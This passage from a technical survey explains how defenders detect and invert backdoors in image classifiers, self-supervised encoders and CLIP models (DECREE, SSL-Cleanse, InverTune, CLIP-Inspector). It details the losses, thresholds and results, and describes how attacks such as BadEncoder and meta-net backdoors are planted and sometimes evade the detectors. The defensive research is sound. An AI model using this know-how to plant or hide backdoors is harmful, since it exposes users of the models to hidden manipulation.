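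| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch, with correctly labelled poison images | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Warp | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Generated for each image | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| Fewer colour levels | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

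With ten classes, a random guess would be right 10% of the time, so several of these results are close to chance. They are also hard to reconcile with FeatureRE's original tests, where it flagged 18 of 20 models with warping triggers and 19 of 20 with generated triggers.

The two experiments measure different things. FeatureRE flags a model when putting the averaged values t into clean features changes the label, even if the edited images don't change it when they pass through the whole classifier. Xu and colleagues tested the edited images. A model could therefore meet FeatureRE's criterion even though the images F produces are rarely classified as the target label, or FeatureRE could flag a backdoored model because of the wrong label. This may explain much of the gap, though neither team tested it. Each team also got the best results for its own method, and the defenders in the later comparison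 had 5% of the training images, many more than ten per class.

BTI-DBF depends heavily on its mask, which separates out the benign features. When Xu and colleagues skipped this step, the method found the target label in 68% of trials for patches and between 22% and 58% for the other triggers. Like FeatureRE, it also depends on using features from a late layer. For warps, it found the target label in 20% of trials with features from the eleventh layer and in 100% with features from the last layer.

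BTI-DBF does not by itself determine whether a model has a backdoor, because a clean classifier also has features left over after the first step, and the generator would learn to change them. Xu and colleagues instead use the generator to repair the model. They train the model to give the edited images their correct labels, which brought the attack success rate below 10% in all their main tests.

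### Neural-activation space

Li and colleagues do without an editing network. They give each clean image its own small change δₓ and require the changes to have a common effect at an inner layer f. For a target label t, they minimise the average over images of

−log pₜ(x + δₓ) + λ ‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖²

The first term is small when the classifier assigns the changed image to t. The second is small when the shift in the image's features is close to μ, the average shift. The search is over pixels, but the defender scores each label using the features, by dividing the spread of the shifts by the length of μ. With a backdoor, the shifts should be large and nearly identical. If three images shift by (3, 4), (3.2, 4.1) and (2.8, 3.9), the ratio is about 0.04. Without a backdoor, each image needs a different shift to be classified as t, and shifts of (3, 4), (4, −3) and (−4, 2) give a ratio of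 about 3.3. The defender looks for a label with an unusually low ratio.

Each image has its own δₓ, so the method does not have to assume anything about how the attacker applies the trigger. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) describes a detector of the same kind and reports that it compares well with published defences.

### A colour filter as the trigger

*UNICORN* compares both kinds of search on CIFAR-10 classifiers backdoored with the same trigger, Instagram's "1977" filter. Neural Cleanse returns, in effect, a semi-transparent sticker that goes on every photograph in the same position. This sticker sent 64% of test images to the attacker's label. UNICORN returns a procedure that recodes an image, replaces part of the code and converts the result back, so it recolours each photograph according to its contents. It succeeded on 97% of test images. A defender has to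 apply this trigger to images to see what it does, because no single picture shows it. In the paper's examples from an ImageNet classifier, UNICORN recovered filter triggers as changes to the whole image, much like the planted ones.

The difference in success also affected detection. Of 20 classifiers with the filter backdoor, Neural Cleanse flagged 2 and UNICORN flagged all 20. Each method also wrongly flagged one of 20 clean classifiers. UNICORN flags a model when a recovered trigger succeeds on more than 90% of images. A sticker that works on 64% falls well below that threshold, even though the model has a backdoor.

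Adding UNICORN's feature constraint to Neural Cleanse, which searches over pixels, helped only slightly against the same filter. The recovered trigger's success rate rose from 64% to 70%, and detection accuracy rose from 52.5% to 55%, where flagging nothing would score 50%. The search needs a form of trigger that can represent a filter, whichever space the loss is measured in. The transformation it recovers may still differ from the planted filter, but it is the same kind of change.

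### What works without labels

In BTI-DBF, the lower part of the classifier acts as an encoder and the upper part acts as a downstream classifier. A defender who has only the encoder can compute features and follow gradients back to the image, but has no classifier to turn the features into a label. The table separates the parts of each method accordingly.

| Method | What needs labels | What can work without them |
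|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE | The search for each target label and the 80% success test | The image-editing network and the limit on how much the masked features vary |
| UNICORN | The target label, or a reference image in its place | The invertible map, the mask and the limit on visible change |
| BTI-DBF | The correct labels of clean images, used to find benign features | The generator's loss, once a mask is available |
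| Li and colleagues | The target label | The agreement between feature shifts |

Deleting the label terms would make both methods fail, because the remaining terms have trivial solutions. FeatureRE could satisfy its limit on variation by masking features that are nearly constant in all clean images, without changing any pixels. In Li and colleagues' method, setting every δₓ to zero would make all the shifts zero, so they would agree perfectly. The label term rules out these solutions by requiring the change to affect the output. For an encoder, a replacement term would have to reward a large change in the embedding as well as agreement between images.

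BTI-DBF comes closest to working on an encoder, since its generator already rewards a large change and never uses the attacker's label. However, it lacks a label-free way to find the benign features. One possibility is to keep the features that preserve the similarities between clean images, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. It might fail on an encoder whose backdoor uses the same features as ordinary images. For example, if a BadEncoder attack targets a truck, a mask that protects the features of trucks could also protect the backdoor.

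## Searching for one trigger that makes all embeddings alike

In Li and colleagues' method, the shifts between images can agree perfectly when nothing in the images has changed. Comparing the embeddings themselves avoids this problem, because ordinary photographs start out with dissimilar embeddings and a search for similar ones has to change the images. Feng and colleagues built their detector, DECREE, on this fact. It needs no labels, no downstream classifier and no guess at the attack target. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which proposes a later detector, credits DECREE as the first work to detect whether an encoder contains a backdoor.

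Feng and colleagues got the idea from a measurement on 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images. They computed the average cosine similarity between the images' embeddings, with and without a planted trigger, on one clean and one backdoored encoder.

| Encoder | Images without the trigger | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

On the clean encoder, the trigger raises the similarity between embeddings by only 0.07, probably because a shared patch makes any set of images look a little more alike. On the backdoored encoder, triggered images have almost the same embedding. Without the trigger, the similarity differs by only 0.025 between the two encoders, so a defender could learn very little from clean images alone.

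A defender doesn't have the planted trigger, so they have to search for one, which they expect to be smaller on a backdoored encoder than on a clean one. Feng and colleagues illustrated this with a two-dimensional plot of triggered embeddings forming a dense area surrounded by clusters of clean ones. Reducing embeddings to two dimensions distorts distances, so the sizes of the recovered triggers are better evidence than the plot.

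### The search

DECREE varies pixels and measures embeddings. Like Neural Cleanse, it splits the trigger into a pattern t and a mask m. The triggered image is

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · t

A mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel and 0 replaces it, which is the opposite of Neural Cleanse. A value of 0.8 here therefore makes the same change as 0.2 in Neural Cleanse.

The search puts the same trigger on a batch of N clean images, passes them through the encoder E and compares every embedding with every other:

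L = −(1/N²) Σₚ Σ_q cos(E(x′ₚ), E(x′_q))

L is −1 if all the embeddings point the same way. The gradient of L passes back through the encoder to the mask and the pattern. DECREE searches for the smallest trigger that gives an L below −0.99, meaning an average similarity above 0.99.

Feng and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as ‖m‖₁, the sum of the mask's entries. Under their stamping equation, however, minimising this sum would give a mask of zeros, which is the largest possible trigger. It replaces every image with the same picture, so the similarity is exactly 1 on any encoder. The quantity to minimise must therefore be the size of 1 − m, which *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) uses in its re-implementation of DECREE.

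A trigger that covers the whole image always meets the similarity constraint, so meeting it is not evidence of a backdoor. Only the size of the trigger can distinguish a backdoored encoder from a clean one.

Gradient descent can't enforce a strict constraint directly. Jin and colleagues replace it with a penalty and minimise

size + 10 · max(0, L + 0.99) + 0.001 · TV(m)

Here size is the average of 1 − m over all pixels. TV(m), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it is lower for compact patches than for scattered pixels. Ignoring the small TV term, a trigger that covers 5% of the image and reaches a similarity of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.45. A trigger that covers 20% and reaches 0.995 has a loss of only 0.20. The search therefore uses a larger trigger if that gets the similarity past 0.99. Above that threshold, it can lower the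 loss only by making the trigger smaller or more compact.

### Why no target is needed

The loss compares triggered images only with one another, yet it does the same work as a comparison with the attack target. To see why, divide each embedding by its length to get a vector uₚ of length 1. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is then the product uₚ · u_q, and the average over all pairs is

(1/N²) Σₚ Σ_q uₚ · u_q = ((1/N) Σₚ uₚ) · ((1/N) Σ_q u_q) = ‖ū‖²

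where ū is the mean of the normalised embeddings. The average similarity is therefore the squared length of the mean. The same expansion appears in work on text embeddings: *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) applies it to the vectors of the tokens in a text. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) uses a version for two sets of vectors, which allows it to store one mean vector for a whole training set instead of every embedding.

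The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. Their four ordered pairs have similarities 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared length is also 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. For (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), which point in nearly the same direction, the average similarity and the squared length of the mean are both 0.98. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, which shortens their mean, so it has length 1 only if they all point the same way.

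If the defender knew the attack target and its normalised embedding r, they could score a trigger by the average similarity between triggered images and the target, which is ū · r. This is at most ‖ū‖, and equals ‖ū‖ when r points in the same direction as ū. The length of the mean is therefore the highest average similarity the triggered images could have to any target. The condition ‖ū‖² > 0.99 means that the triggered embeddings have an average similarity of more than √0.99, or about 0.995, to some direction. The search finds that direction without being given the target, whereas UNICORN's encoder test needed a reference image from the class the attacker had chosen.

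After a successful search, ū is also an estimate of the target's embedding. A defender could compare it with the embeddings of known images or captions to get an idea of the attacker's target. Feng and colleagues do not do this and base their decision on the size of the trigger alone.

The loss treats every direction equally, so it doesn't distinguish a planted target from any other point where embeddings happen to gather. If a small pattern can bring image embeddings together on a clean encoder, DECREE's search will favor that pattern too.

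The sum also includes each image paired with itself, which always has a similarity of 1. With two images, pairs of different images would need a similarity of only 0.98 for the average to reach 0.99. Feng and colleagues use batches of 128, for which the required similarity is 0.9899, so the self-pairs make almost no difference.

### The threshold

DECREE turns the trigger's size into a proportion so that encoders with different input sizes can share one threshold:

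PL¹ = ‖1 − m‖₁ / ‖x̂‖₁

The denominator is the norm of an all-white image, the largest possible input. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, this norm is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The numerator counts each mask entry once per colour channel. DECREE flags an encoder when PL¹ is below 0.1.

A solid 10 × 10 patch on such an image measures 300, or 9.8% of the maximum, so DECREE flags the encoder. A solid 11 × 11 patch measures 363, or 11.8%, so DECREE does not flag the encoder. The measurement depends on the mask's strength as well as its area. A 14 × 14 patch that replaces each pixel only halfway measures 294, or 9.6%, so DECREE would flag the encoder.

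These sizes are of the trigger the search recovers, which may be smaller than the planted one. Feng and colleagues planted square triggers of five sizes in CIFAR-10 encoders, and all the recovered triggers were well below the threshold.

| Planted square | Share of the image | PL¹ of the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2.4% | 0.012 |
| 7 × 7 | 4.8% | 0.014 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 0.037 |
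| 12 × 12 | 14.0% | 0.044 |
| 14 × 14 | 19.1% | 0.049 |

They explain that an encoder learns only part of the trigger during the attack, so part of it is enough to activate the backdoor. They also argue that a trigger covering more than a fifth of an image would be too conspicuous for an attacker to use. Colour had a larger effect than position. In tests with five encoders per setting, white squares gave average PL¹ values from 0.037 to 0.044 wherever they were placed, while green and purple squares gave about 0.08. Some individual encoders with coloured triggers may therefore have come close to passing as clean.

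On larger images, the recovered trigger can be bigger than the planted one. For one ImageNet encoder, the planted 24 × 24 square had a size of 1,728 and the recovered trigger had a size of 7,932. Either the planted square did not raise the similarity to 0.99 by itself, or the search stopped before it found the smallest trigger.

Because of the second possibility, a large recovered trigger shows only that this search found nothing smaller, whereas a small one proves that a small trigger exists, which the defender can confirm on new images. Neural Cleanse has the same weakness, but its anomaly index compares labels that all went through the same search, while DECREE uses a fixed threshold. A stronger optimiser, such as Pixel's, might shrink the triggers of clean encoders as well, and DECREE would then need a lower threshold.

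The margin on the clean side is modest. Feng and colleagues show one clean and one backdoored encoder for each of six settings. The backdoored encoders score between 0.043 and 0.054, and the clean ones between 0.111 and 0.191. The triggers recovered from backdoored encoders gather toward the lower right corner, where the planted square was, while those from clean encoders spread over the whole image.

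### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. The attack targets were a traffic sign, the digit one and a truck, given either as an image or as a word in a caption. DECREE flagged 330 of the backdoored encoders and two of the clean ones.

| Training data and architecture | Type of target | Backdoored encoders flagged | Clean encoders flagged |
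|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Image | 90 of 90 | 2 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | Image | 90 of 90 | 0 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Image | 45 of 45 | 0 of 15 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | Image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, ResNet50 | Image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, ResNet50 | Text | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

Both false alarms came from the smallest architecture, where they are 7% of the clean encoders. The overall false alarm rate is 1.8%, and how much that matters in practice depends on how rare backdoored encoders are.

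Ranking the encoders by trigger size separated backdoored from clean ones even better than the fixed threshold did. In a randomly chosen pair of one backdoored and one clean encoder, the backdoored one had the smaller trigger 99.8% of the time.

DECREE found 9 of the 12 backdoored encoders in that group and passed all 12 clean ones, for an accuracy of 87.5%. The three it missed all had the word "one" as their target. Feng and colleagues attribute the misses to the fact that a text target covers several captions, so triggered images may spread out over the captions' different embeddings. This spread can have a large effect when the limit on average similarity is 0.99. If half the triggered images had the embedding of one caption and half that of another, and the two captions had a similarity of c, the average over all pairs would be (1 + c)/2, which exceeds 0.99 only if c exceeds 0.98. For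 captions with a similarity of 0.9, the average would be 0.95, and the search would have to enlarge the trigger to reach the limit.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues used the same 18 caption templates for "priority" and "truck", and DECREE found all 24 of those encoders. Perhaps "one" produces a looser group of captions because it seldom names an object in ordinary text, but no experiment tested this.

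They suggest raising the threshold slightly when the defender expects a text target. This would work on CLIP encoders, because trigger size completely separated the clean encoders from the backdoored ones, but it would be risky as a general rule. A threshold of 0.12 would flag two of the six clean examples above, the ones that scored 0.111 and 0.118.

### Speed and the choice of images

DECREE took about 16 seconds for a ResNet18 encoder and 20 seconds for a ResNet34, both trained on CIFAR-10. On the same encoders, Neural Cleanse took 5 to 10 minutes and ABS 3 to 6 minutes, and both also needed a downstream classifier that took more than an hour to train. DECREE is faster mainly because it computes one trigger per encoder instead of one per label. These times are for images of 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 has 49 times as many pixels, so DECREE probably takes considerably longer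 on encoders for images of that size.

The search needs few images. The average PL¹ for one type of backdoored encoder was 0.037 with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 0.034 with 50.

The images used for scanning don't have to come from the encoder's own training data. Feng and colleagues scanned CIFAR-10 encoders with STL-10 as the shadow dataset, and the sizes of the recovered triggers still clearly separated clean encoders from backdoored ones. They argue that the attack links the trigger to a target embedding whatever else the image shows, so any varied set of images should reveal the link. But STL-10, like CIFAR-10, consists of animals and vehicles, so medical scans or satellite photographs would have been a harder test.

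They also count the CLIP results as evidence, because OpenAI never published CLIP's training images. However, they fine-tuned the downloaded CLIP encoder on ImageNet before testing, and their code repository supplies only CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. If they used ImageNet for the search, the encoders had already been trained on images of that kind.

### Which backdoors entered the test

Feng and colleagues tested only strong attacks. For the 297 encoders with an image target, the attack success rate on the intended downstream task had to be at least 99%. An attacker who wants a reliable backdoor would aim for a similar rate, but the detection rate doesn't cover weaker backdoors.

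Feng and colleagues made the 36 encoders with a text target by reproducing Carlini and Terzis's attack, fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on triggered images paired with the target captions. They scored these encoders with Carlini and Terzis's backdoor z-score, which measures by how many standard deviations the similarity between triggered images exceeds the similarity between ordinary images. They required a score above 2.5. Carlini and Terzis had measured similarities of 0.78 for triggered images and 0.1 for ordinary ones, a difference of about five standard deviations.

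This rule selects encoders for the same property that DECREE looks for. A high z-score means that triggered images have similar embeddings, so the test excluded any text-target attack that worked without making the embeddings similar. We therefore can't infer how common those excluded attacks are from the 33 detections out of 36.

However, the test's threshold was much lower than DECREE's. By Carlini and Terzis's figures, one standard deviation is about 0.14, so a score of 2.5 would correspond to a similarity of roughly 0.44. An encoder could pass that test even if its planted trigger produced a similarity far below the 0.99 that DECREE's search requires. DECREE could still flag the encoder by finding a different trigger that makes the embeddings more similar than the attacker's does, as long as that trigger covers less than a tenth of the image.

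The test also included only fixed patches that work on every image, the kind of trigger a mask and pattern can represent. When Feng and colleagues used a warp or a trigger generated separately for each image in the BadEncoder attack, its success rate was about 10%, no better than chance with ten classes. They concluded that such triggers hardly work on encoders. DECREE also missed a weak attack and one with a pervasive trigger, which they place outside the threat they set out to detect.

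### Tests by other teams

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, ran DECREE on two much larger encoders: a version of CLIP, and EVA, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Chatbots such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 use these encoders to process pictures. Both are transformers, whereas all of Feng and colleagues' encoders were ResNets. Liu and Zhang planted backdoors with the BadEncoder method, and DECREE gave every backdoored encoder a PL¹ below 0.1.

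The EVA result is good evidence that DECREE works on another architecture, because the backdoor worked on at least 99% of images. The CLIP result is harder to interpret because the attack succeeded only about 2% of the time and badly damaged the encoder. The embeddings of clean images had a similarity of only 0.55 to the original ones, and LLaVA's answers about ordinary pictures became much worse. DECREE may have flagged this encoder because it gave many different images similar embeddings, whether or not the trigger worked. Users would want to know about such damage, but detecting it is different from detecting a hidden backdoor.

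Jin and colleagues also checked for false alarms on ten clean models, and their version of DECREE, with the same limits of 0.99 and 0.1, flagged none of them. Both teams ran these tests to show that their own new attacks could evade DECREE, and both attacks did.

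## Replacing the missing label with clusters or text

DECREE has only one trigger per encoder to judge. Several later methods instead build a list of candidate targets so they can compare triggers within one model, as Neural Cleanse does. The candidates can be clusters of embeddings for an image encoder, or class names for CLIP, since its text encoder can embed them.

### Clusters in place of classes

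Images of the same class tend to have similar embeddings, so a defender can recover rough classes by grouping the embeddings of unlabelled images. SSL-Cleanse, a detector by Zheng and colleagues, sorts the embeddings into clusters and searches for a trigger that moves other images into each cluster. If one cluster needs a much smaller trigger than the rest, SSL-Cleanse flags the encoder, much as Neural Cleanse uses its anomaly index to pick out a label.

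The defender first has to decide how many clusters there are. A common guide is the silhouette score, which for one image is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance from the image's embedding to the other embeddings in its cluster, and b is the average distance to the embeddings in the nearest other cluster. If a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. An image that lies closer to another cluster than to its own has a negative score. The average score over all images measures how well a given number of clusters fits the data.

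The average score fluctuates irregularly as the number of clusters changes, and an accidental peak can lead to the wrong choice. Zheng and colleagues therefore smooth the scores before choosing. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, smoothing changed the choice from 20 clusters to 100.

With 20 clusters, each would contain five classes on average. If the attack target is a truck, a cluster that mixed trucks with buses, trains, cars and tractors would represent it poorly, and the trigger that reaches that cluster might not be unusually small. Too many clusters could split the trucks among several, each of which might be easy to reach, so none would stand out as much.

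For each cluster k, SSL-Cleanse computes two triggers. The two losses have the same first part:

distance(f(x′), cluster k) + λ · area

distance(f(x′), cluster k) + λ · magnitude

The first part measures how far the embeddings of the triggered images x′ are from those of the cluster. Area is the share of the image that the trigger covers, magnitude is how strongly it changes the pixels, and λ sets how heavily large triggers are penalized.

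Patch triggers cover a small area, while pervasive triggers change each pixel only slightly. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a 5 × 5 patch might change 25 pixels by 150 brightness levels each, while a pervasive trigger might change all 1,024 pixels by 4 levels. A penalty on area would steer the search towards the patch, and a penalty on magnitude would steer it towards the pervasive trigger. A defender who doesn't know which kind the attacker used has to run both searches.

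Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 600 clean and 600 backdoored encoders and reached an accuracy of 81.33%. On ImageNet-100, it detected 239 of the 300 backdoored encoders (about 80%) and raised false alarms on 46 of the 300 clean ones (about 15%). At these rates, a scan of 1,000 such encoders, 10 of them backdoored, would detect about 8 of the 10 and also flag about 152 clean encoders.

DECREE made far fewer errors in its own tests, but those tests mostly used BadEncoder backdoors, which are stronger than the poisoning-only backdoors that Zheng and colleagues studied. A trigger that works on only some images is harder to recover, so the two detection rates are weak evidence of which method is better. The false alarm rates are easier to compare because clean encoders contain no attack, and SSL-Cleanse's rate is clearly higher.

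### Triggered images outside the clusters

A cluster can replace a label only if it contains the attack target, so a missing cluster causes the same problem as a missing class in a downstream classifier. Covering more possible targets is easier with clusters than with labels because the defender can add unlabelled images, but the defender still has to guess what kinds of images to add.

*DEFUSE* (Chen et al.) groups clustering methods with those that depend too much on prior knowledge. The clusters are in effect pseudo-labels computed in advance, which the paper describes as difficult to obtain in practice.

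Triggered images may also form their own cluster. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) uses this to find poisoned images in a training set. The method masks different parts of an image, one at a time, and assigns each masked copy to a cluster. Most masks leave the image in the same cluster, but one that hides the trigger can change the cluster or move the image away from its centre. Adding up the masks, weighted by their effect, therefore shows where the trigger is. The method requires the poisoned training images, which someone who downloads an encoder doesn't have.

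SSL-Cleanse can't detect a separate cluster of triggered images, because the defender clusters only clean ones. How much this matters depends on the attack. Under CTRL, plots of the embeddings show triggered images mixed in with clean images of the target class, so a search aimed at that class is aimed at the right region of feature space. But when Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted the image embeddings of a backdoored CLIP model in *InverTune*, the triggered images formed a new cluster, no closer to clean images of the target class. The model still classified them as the target because their embeddings were close to the target's text embedding.

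Both observations rest on two-dimensional plots. The CLIP result is still plausible, because an attack on image-text training pulls triggered images towards a caption, whose embedding may differ from those of the pictures it describes. When the attack's target is text, it makes more sense to search for a trigger that moves images towards a text embedding.

### Finding the target among class names

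A CLIP model has no fixed set of classes, so Sun and colleagues use ImageNet's 1,000 class names as candidates. They found a quicker way to choose a name than running a separate trigger search for each one, as Neural Cleanse does.

They compute a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes the model misclassify many different images when added to them. The search for it doesn't favour any class. In a clean model, according to Sun and colleagues, the resulting errors are spread fairly evenly over the classes. In a backdoored model, the planted shortcut offers an easy way to cause an error, so the errors lean towards the attacker's target. They pick the class whose share of the predictions rises most:

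target = the class y with the largest P_adv(y) − P_clean(y)

P_clean is the share of ordinary images that the model assigns to y, and P_adv is the share after the perturbation.

Sun and colleagues tested this on CLIP models with six kinds of backdoor, all targeting "mushroom". BadEncoder altered the image encoder directly. The other attacks fine-tuned CLIP on 500,000 image-caption pairs, of which 0.3% were poisoned. The table gives the rise in percentage points for "mushroom" and the class that came second. Its last two columns give the success rates of the planted trigger and the one recovered in the next step.

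| Attack | Planted trigger | Rise for "mushroom" | Second-largest rise | Planted trigger's success | Recovered trigger's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Patch of random noise | 39.9 | 23.3 (echidna) | 87.7% | 83.7% |
| Blended | Faint random image | 61.1 | 4.8 (doormat) | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| SIG | Faint vertical stripes | 37.4 | 17.6 (agaric) | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| WaNet | Slight warp | 26.4 | 26.0 (agaric) | 96.2% | 90.8% |
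| BadEncoder | White square | 4.2 | 0.6 (pillow) | 80.1% | 75.6% |
| BadCLIP | Optimised patch | 97.2 | 2.1 (agaric) | 98.4% | 89.7% |

"Mushroom" came first every time, but the margins varied widely. With BadCLIP, the perturbation moved almost every image to the target class. With WaNet, "mushroom" beat "agaric", which is itself a kind of mushroom, by fewer than 200 images out of 50,000. The BadEncoder model labelled 422 images as mushrooms even before perturbation, while the other five models each did so for between 6 and 76 images. That bias alone might have made a defender suspicious.

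The rule returns a class even for a clean model, because some class always has the largest rise. Sun and colleagues give the detailed counts only for backdoored models and set no minimum for the rise. A minimum that caught BadEncoder would have to be below 4.2 points, and their results don't show whether clean models stay under that. InverTune therefore identifies the likely target class in a model the defender already suspects, but it hasn't been shown to detect which models have backdoors.

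### Inverting a trigger across images and text

With a target chosen, Sun and colleagues search for a trigger, using a mask m and a pattern as Neural Cleanse does. The loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

5 · L_align + 0.5 · L_emb + L_sim + 0.01 · ‖m‖₁

The alignment term compares the triggered image with the text embedding of every class name:

L_align = −log [ exp(sim(E_I(x′), E_T(y*))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(E_I(x′), E_T(yⱼ))/τ) ]

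E_I and E_T are the image and text encoders, y* is the suspected target, and the sum runs over all class names. This is SimCLR's contrastive loss with class names in place of other images. It falls when the triggered image moves closer to "mushroom" and further from the other names.

The second term keeps the image from moving more than it has to:

L_emb = ‖ u(x′) − u(x) ‖

Here u(x) is the image's embedding divided by its length. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart, so a normalized embedding that has a similarity of 0.8 with the original has moved by about 0.63.

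The other two terms apply to pixels. L_sim is 1 − SSIM(x′, x), which is small when the two images look alike, and ‖m‖₁ penalises a large mask. The search varies pixels and evaluates the result using the image embeddings, their relation to the text embeddings, and the pixels themselves.

The alignment term rewards any move towards the target's text, while the embedding term keeps each image near its own starting point. A trigger can succeed even if the triggered images have quite different embeddings, as long as each is closer to "mushroom" than to any other name. DECREE's loss would reject such a trigger because it requires nearly identical embeddings. The search can use a weaker condition here because the target is known.

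The balance between the terms affects the result. With BadCLIP, the recovered trigger worked on 89.7% of images at the chosen weight of 0.5 for L_emb, 79.9% at a weight of 0.1 and 57.2% at a weight of 5. The weight on the mask mattered even more for triggers that cover the whole image. When Sun and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.1, success fell from 90% to 10% for Blended, from 91% to 20% for WaNet and from 76% to almost nothing for SIG. Success fell less for the BadNet and BadEncoder patches, to 43% and 63%, but it fell to 21% for BadCLIP's patch, so area alone doesn't determine how a trigger responds to the penalty. On the whole, these results support Zheng and colleagues' decision to run a separate search for pervasive triggers.

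Sun and colleagues use the recovered trigger to repair the model. They compare activations on clean and triggered images, find the neurons that respond most to the trigger and retrain only those. After this repair, the planted triggers succeeded about 1% of the time or less on ImageNet. Zero-shot accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points for five of the attacks and rose for BadEncoder, which had lowered accuracy when it was planted.

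They also tried repairing the models with the universal perturbation instead of a recovered trigger. The planted triggers still worked 53% of the time on average, and the perturbed images had embeddings far from those of the triggered ones. So the perturbation can point to the target without activating the backdoor the way the trigger does, and the second search is needed.

The identification results are all for one target, which was on the list. Sun and colleagues repeated the repair with "banana", "lemon" and "ski" as BadCLIP targets, which are also ImageNet classes, and again reduced the success rate to between 1% and 1.5%.

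### A backdoor outside the encoder

SSL-Cleanse and DECREE both assume that a backdoor changes the encoder's outputs. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the backdoor leaves those outputs unchanged.

A company with little data may pay a training service to adapt CLIP to its own classes. One way to do this with little compute is prompt tuning, which freezes both of CLIP's encoders and learns the text that accompanies each class name. In CoCoOp, the version that Jindal and colleagues examine, a small network called the meta-net produces extra input vectors for each image. The text encoder receives these vectors with the class name, in place of fixed words like "a photo of a", so the text embedding for "dog" can differ between images. Otherwise the model classifies images as in zero-shot use.

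A dishonest training service can hide a backdoor in the meta-net. The trigger shifts the image's embedding only slightly, but the meta-net responds with a very different set of input vectors, and these turn the text embeddings so that the attacker's class becomes the best match. Jindal and colleagues show that the image embeddings of clean and triggered images largely overlap, while the meta-net's outputs for triggered images form a tight cluster. (The attack that first did this is also called BadCLIP, but it is not the BadCLIP in Sun and colleagues' tests.)

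An encoder scanner can't detect this, because the image encoder in the backdoored product has the same weights as the one in a clean product. Any test that examines only the encoder must give the same result for both, so the defender has to test the whole classifier. This also makes the missing label less of a problem, because a classifier built for a company comes with a list of class names.

### Searching with a fixed limit on the trigger

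For each class c, CLIP-Inspector looks for one perturbation δ that makes unrelated images look like members of c. It minimises

L(δ) = −average over x of [ l_c(x + δ) − max l_c′(x + δ) ], with |δ| ≤ 4/255 at every pixel

where l_c is the similarity between the image's embedding and the text embedding of class c, and the maximum is over all the other classes. The bracket is the margin by which c beats its strongest rival. If the similarity is 0.31 for c and 0.27 for the best of the others, the image contributes −0.04 to the loss. If the rival has 0.35, it contributes +0.04.

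The search makes one pass of 32 steps over 1,000 unlabelled images from classes that aren't on the list. Because none of the images belongs to c, a perturbation that makes the model classify most of them as c is suspicious. Jindal and colleagues compared the margin loss with two simpler ones on models with the BadCLIP backdoor, whose own trigger works about 99% of the time. Triggers recovered with the margin loss worked on 91% of images, compared with 81% for cross-entropy and 78% for raising l_c without regard to the rivals.

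Neural Cleanse lets the trigger grow until it works and then measures its size, whereas CLIP-Inspector limits the change to 4 brightness levels out of 255 and measures how well the trigger works. In a clean model that Jindal and colleagues trained for Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, Neural Cleanse found a trigger that worked on 99.6% of images, while CLIP-Inspector's trigger for the same class worked on 7.5%. In the model with the BadCLIP backdoor, the triggers for the target class worked on 99.5% of images with Neural Cleanse and 94.7% with CLIP-Inspector. A high success rate is therefore strong evidence of a backdoor with CLIP-Inspector, but not with Neural Cleanse.

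The score for each class combines the success rate of its trigger with the average loss during the search:

S(c) = z_success(c) − z_loss(c)

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which class c differs from the average across classes. If the success rate for one class is 4 standard deviations above average and its loss is 3 below, its score is 4 − (−3) = 7. Jindal and colleagues then standardise the scores in the same way and flag the model if the highest standardised score exceeds 2.

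That threshold seems low for 50 classes. If a clean model's standardised scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 50 would exceed 2 about two times in three, but CLIP-Inspector flagged only one clean model in ten. An additional rule may explain the difference. In a later experiment, Jindal and colleagues disregard a score when the recovered trigger works on less than half of the images, and in the clean Caltech101 model no trigger worked on more than about 34%. Some of the published scores are also over 13, although a standardised score among 50 classes can't exceed 7, so these are probably values of S(c) before the last step. Both points are worth checking when reimplementing the detector.

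### CLIP-Inspector against Neural Cleanse and Pixel

Jindal and colleagues trained 50 models, one clean and four backdoored on each of ten datasets. The attacks were BadCLIP, Blended, WaNet and SIBA. SIBA's trigger is faint and limited to about 3% of the pixels. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, compared with 40 for a detector that flags every model as backdoored.

They ran adapted versions of Neural Cleanse and Pixel on the same models. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

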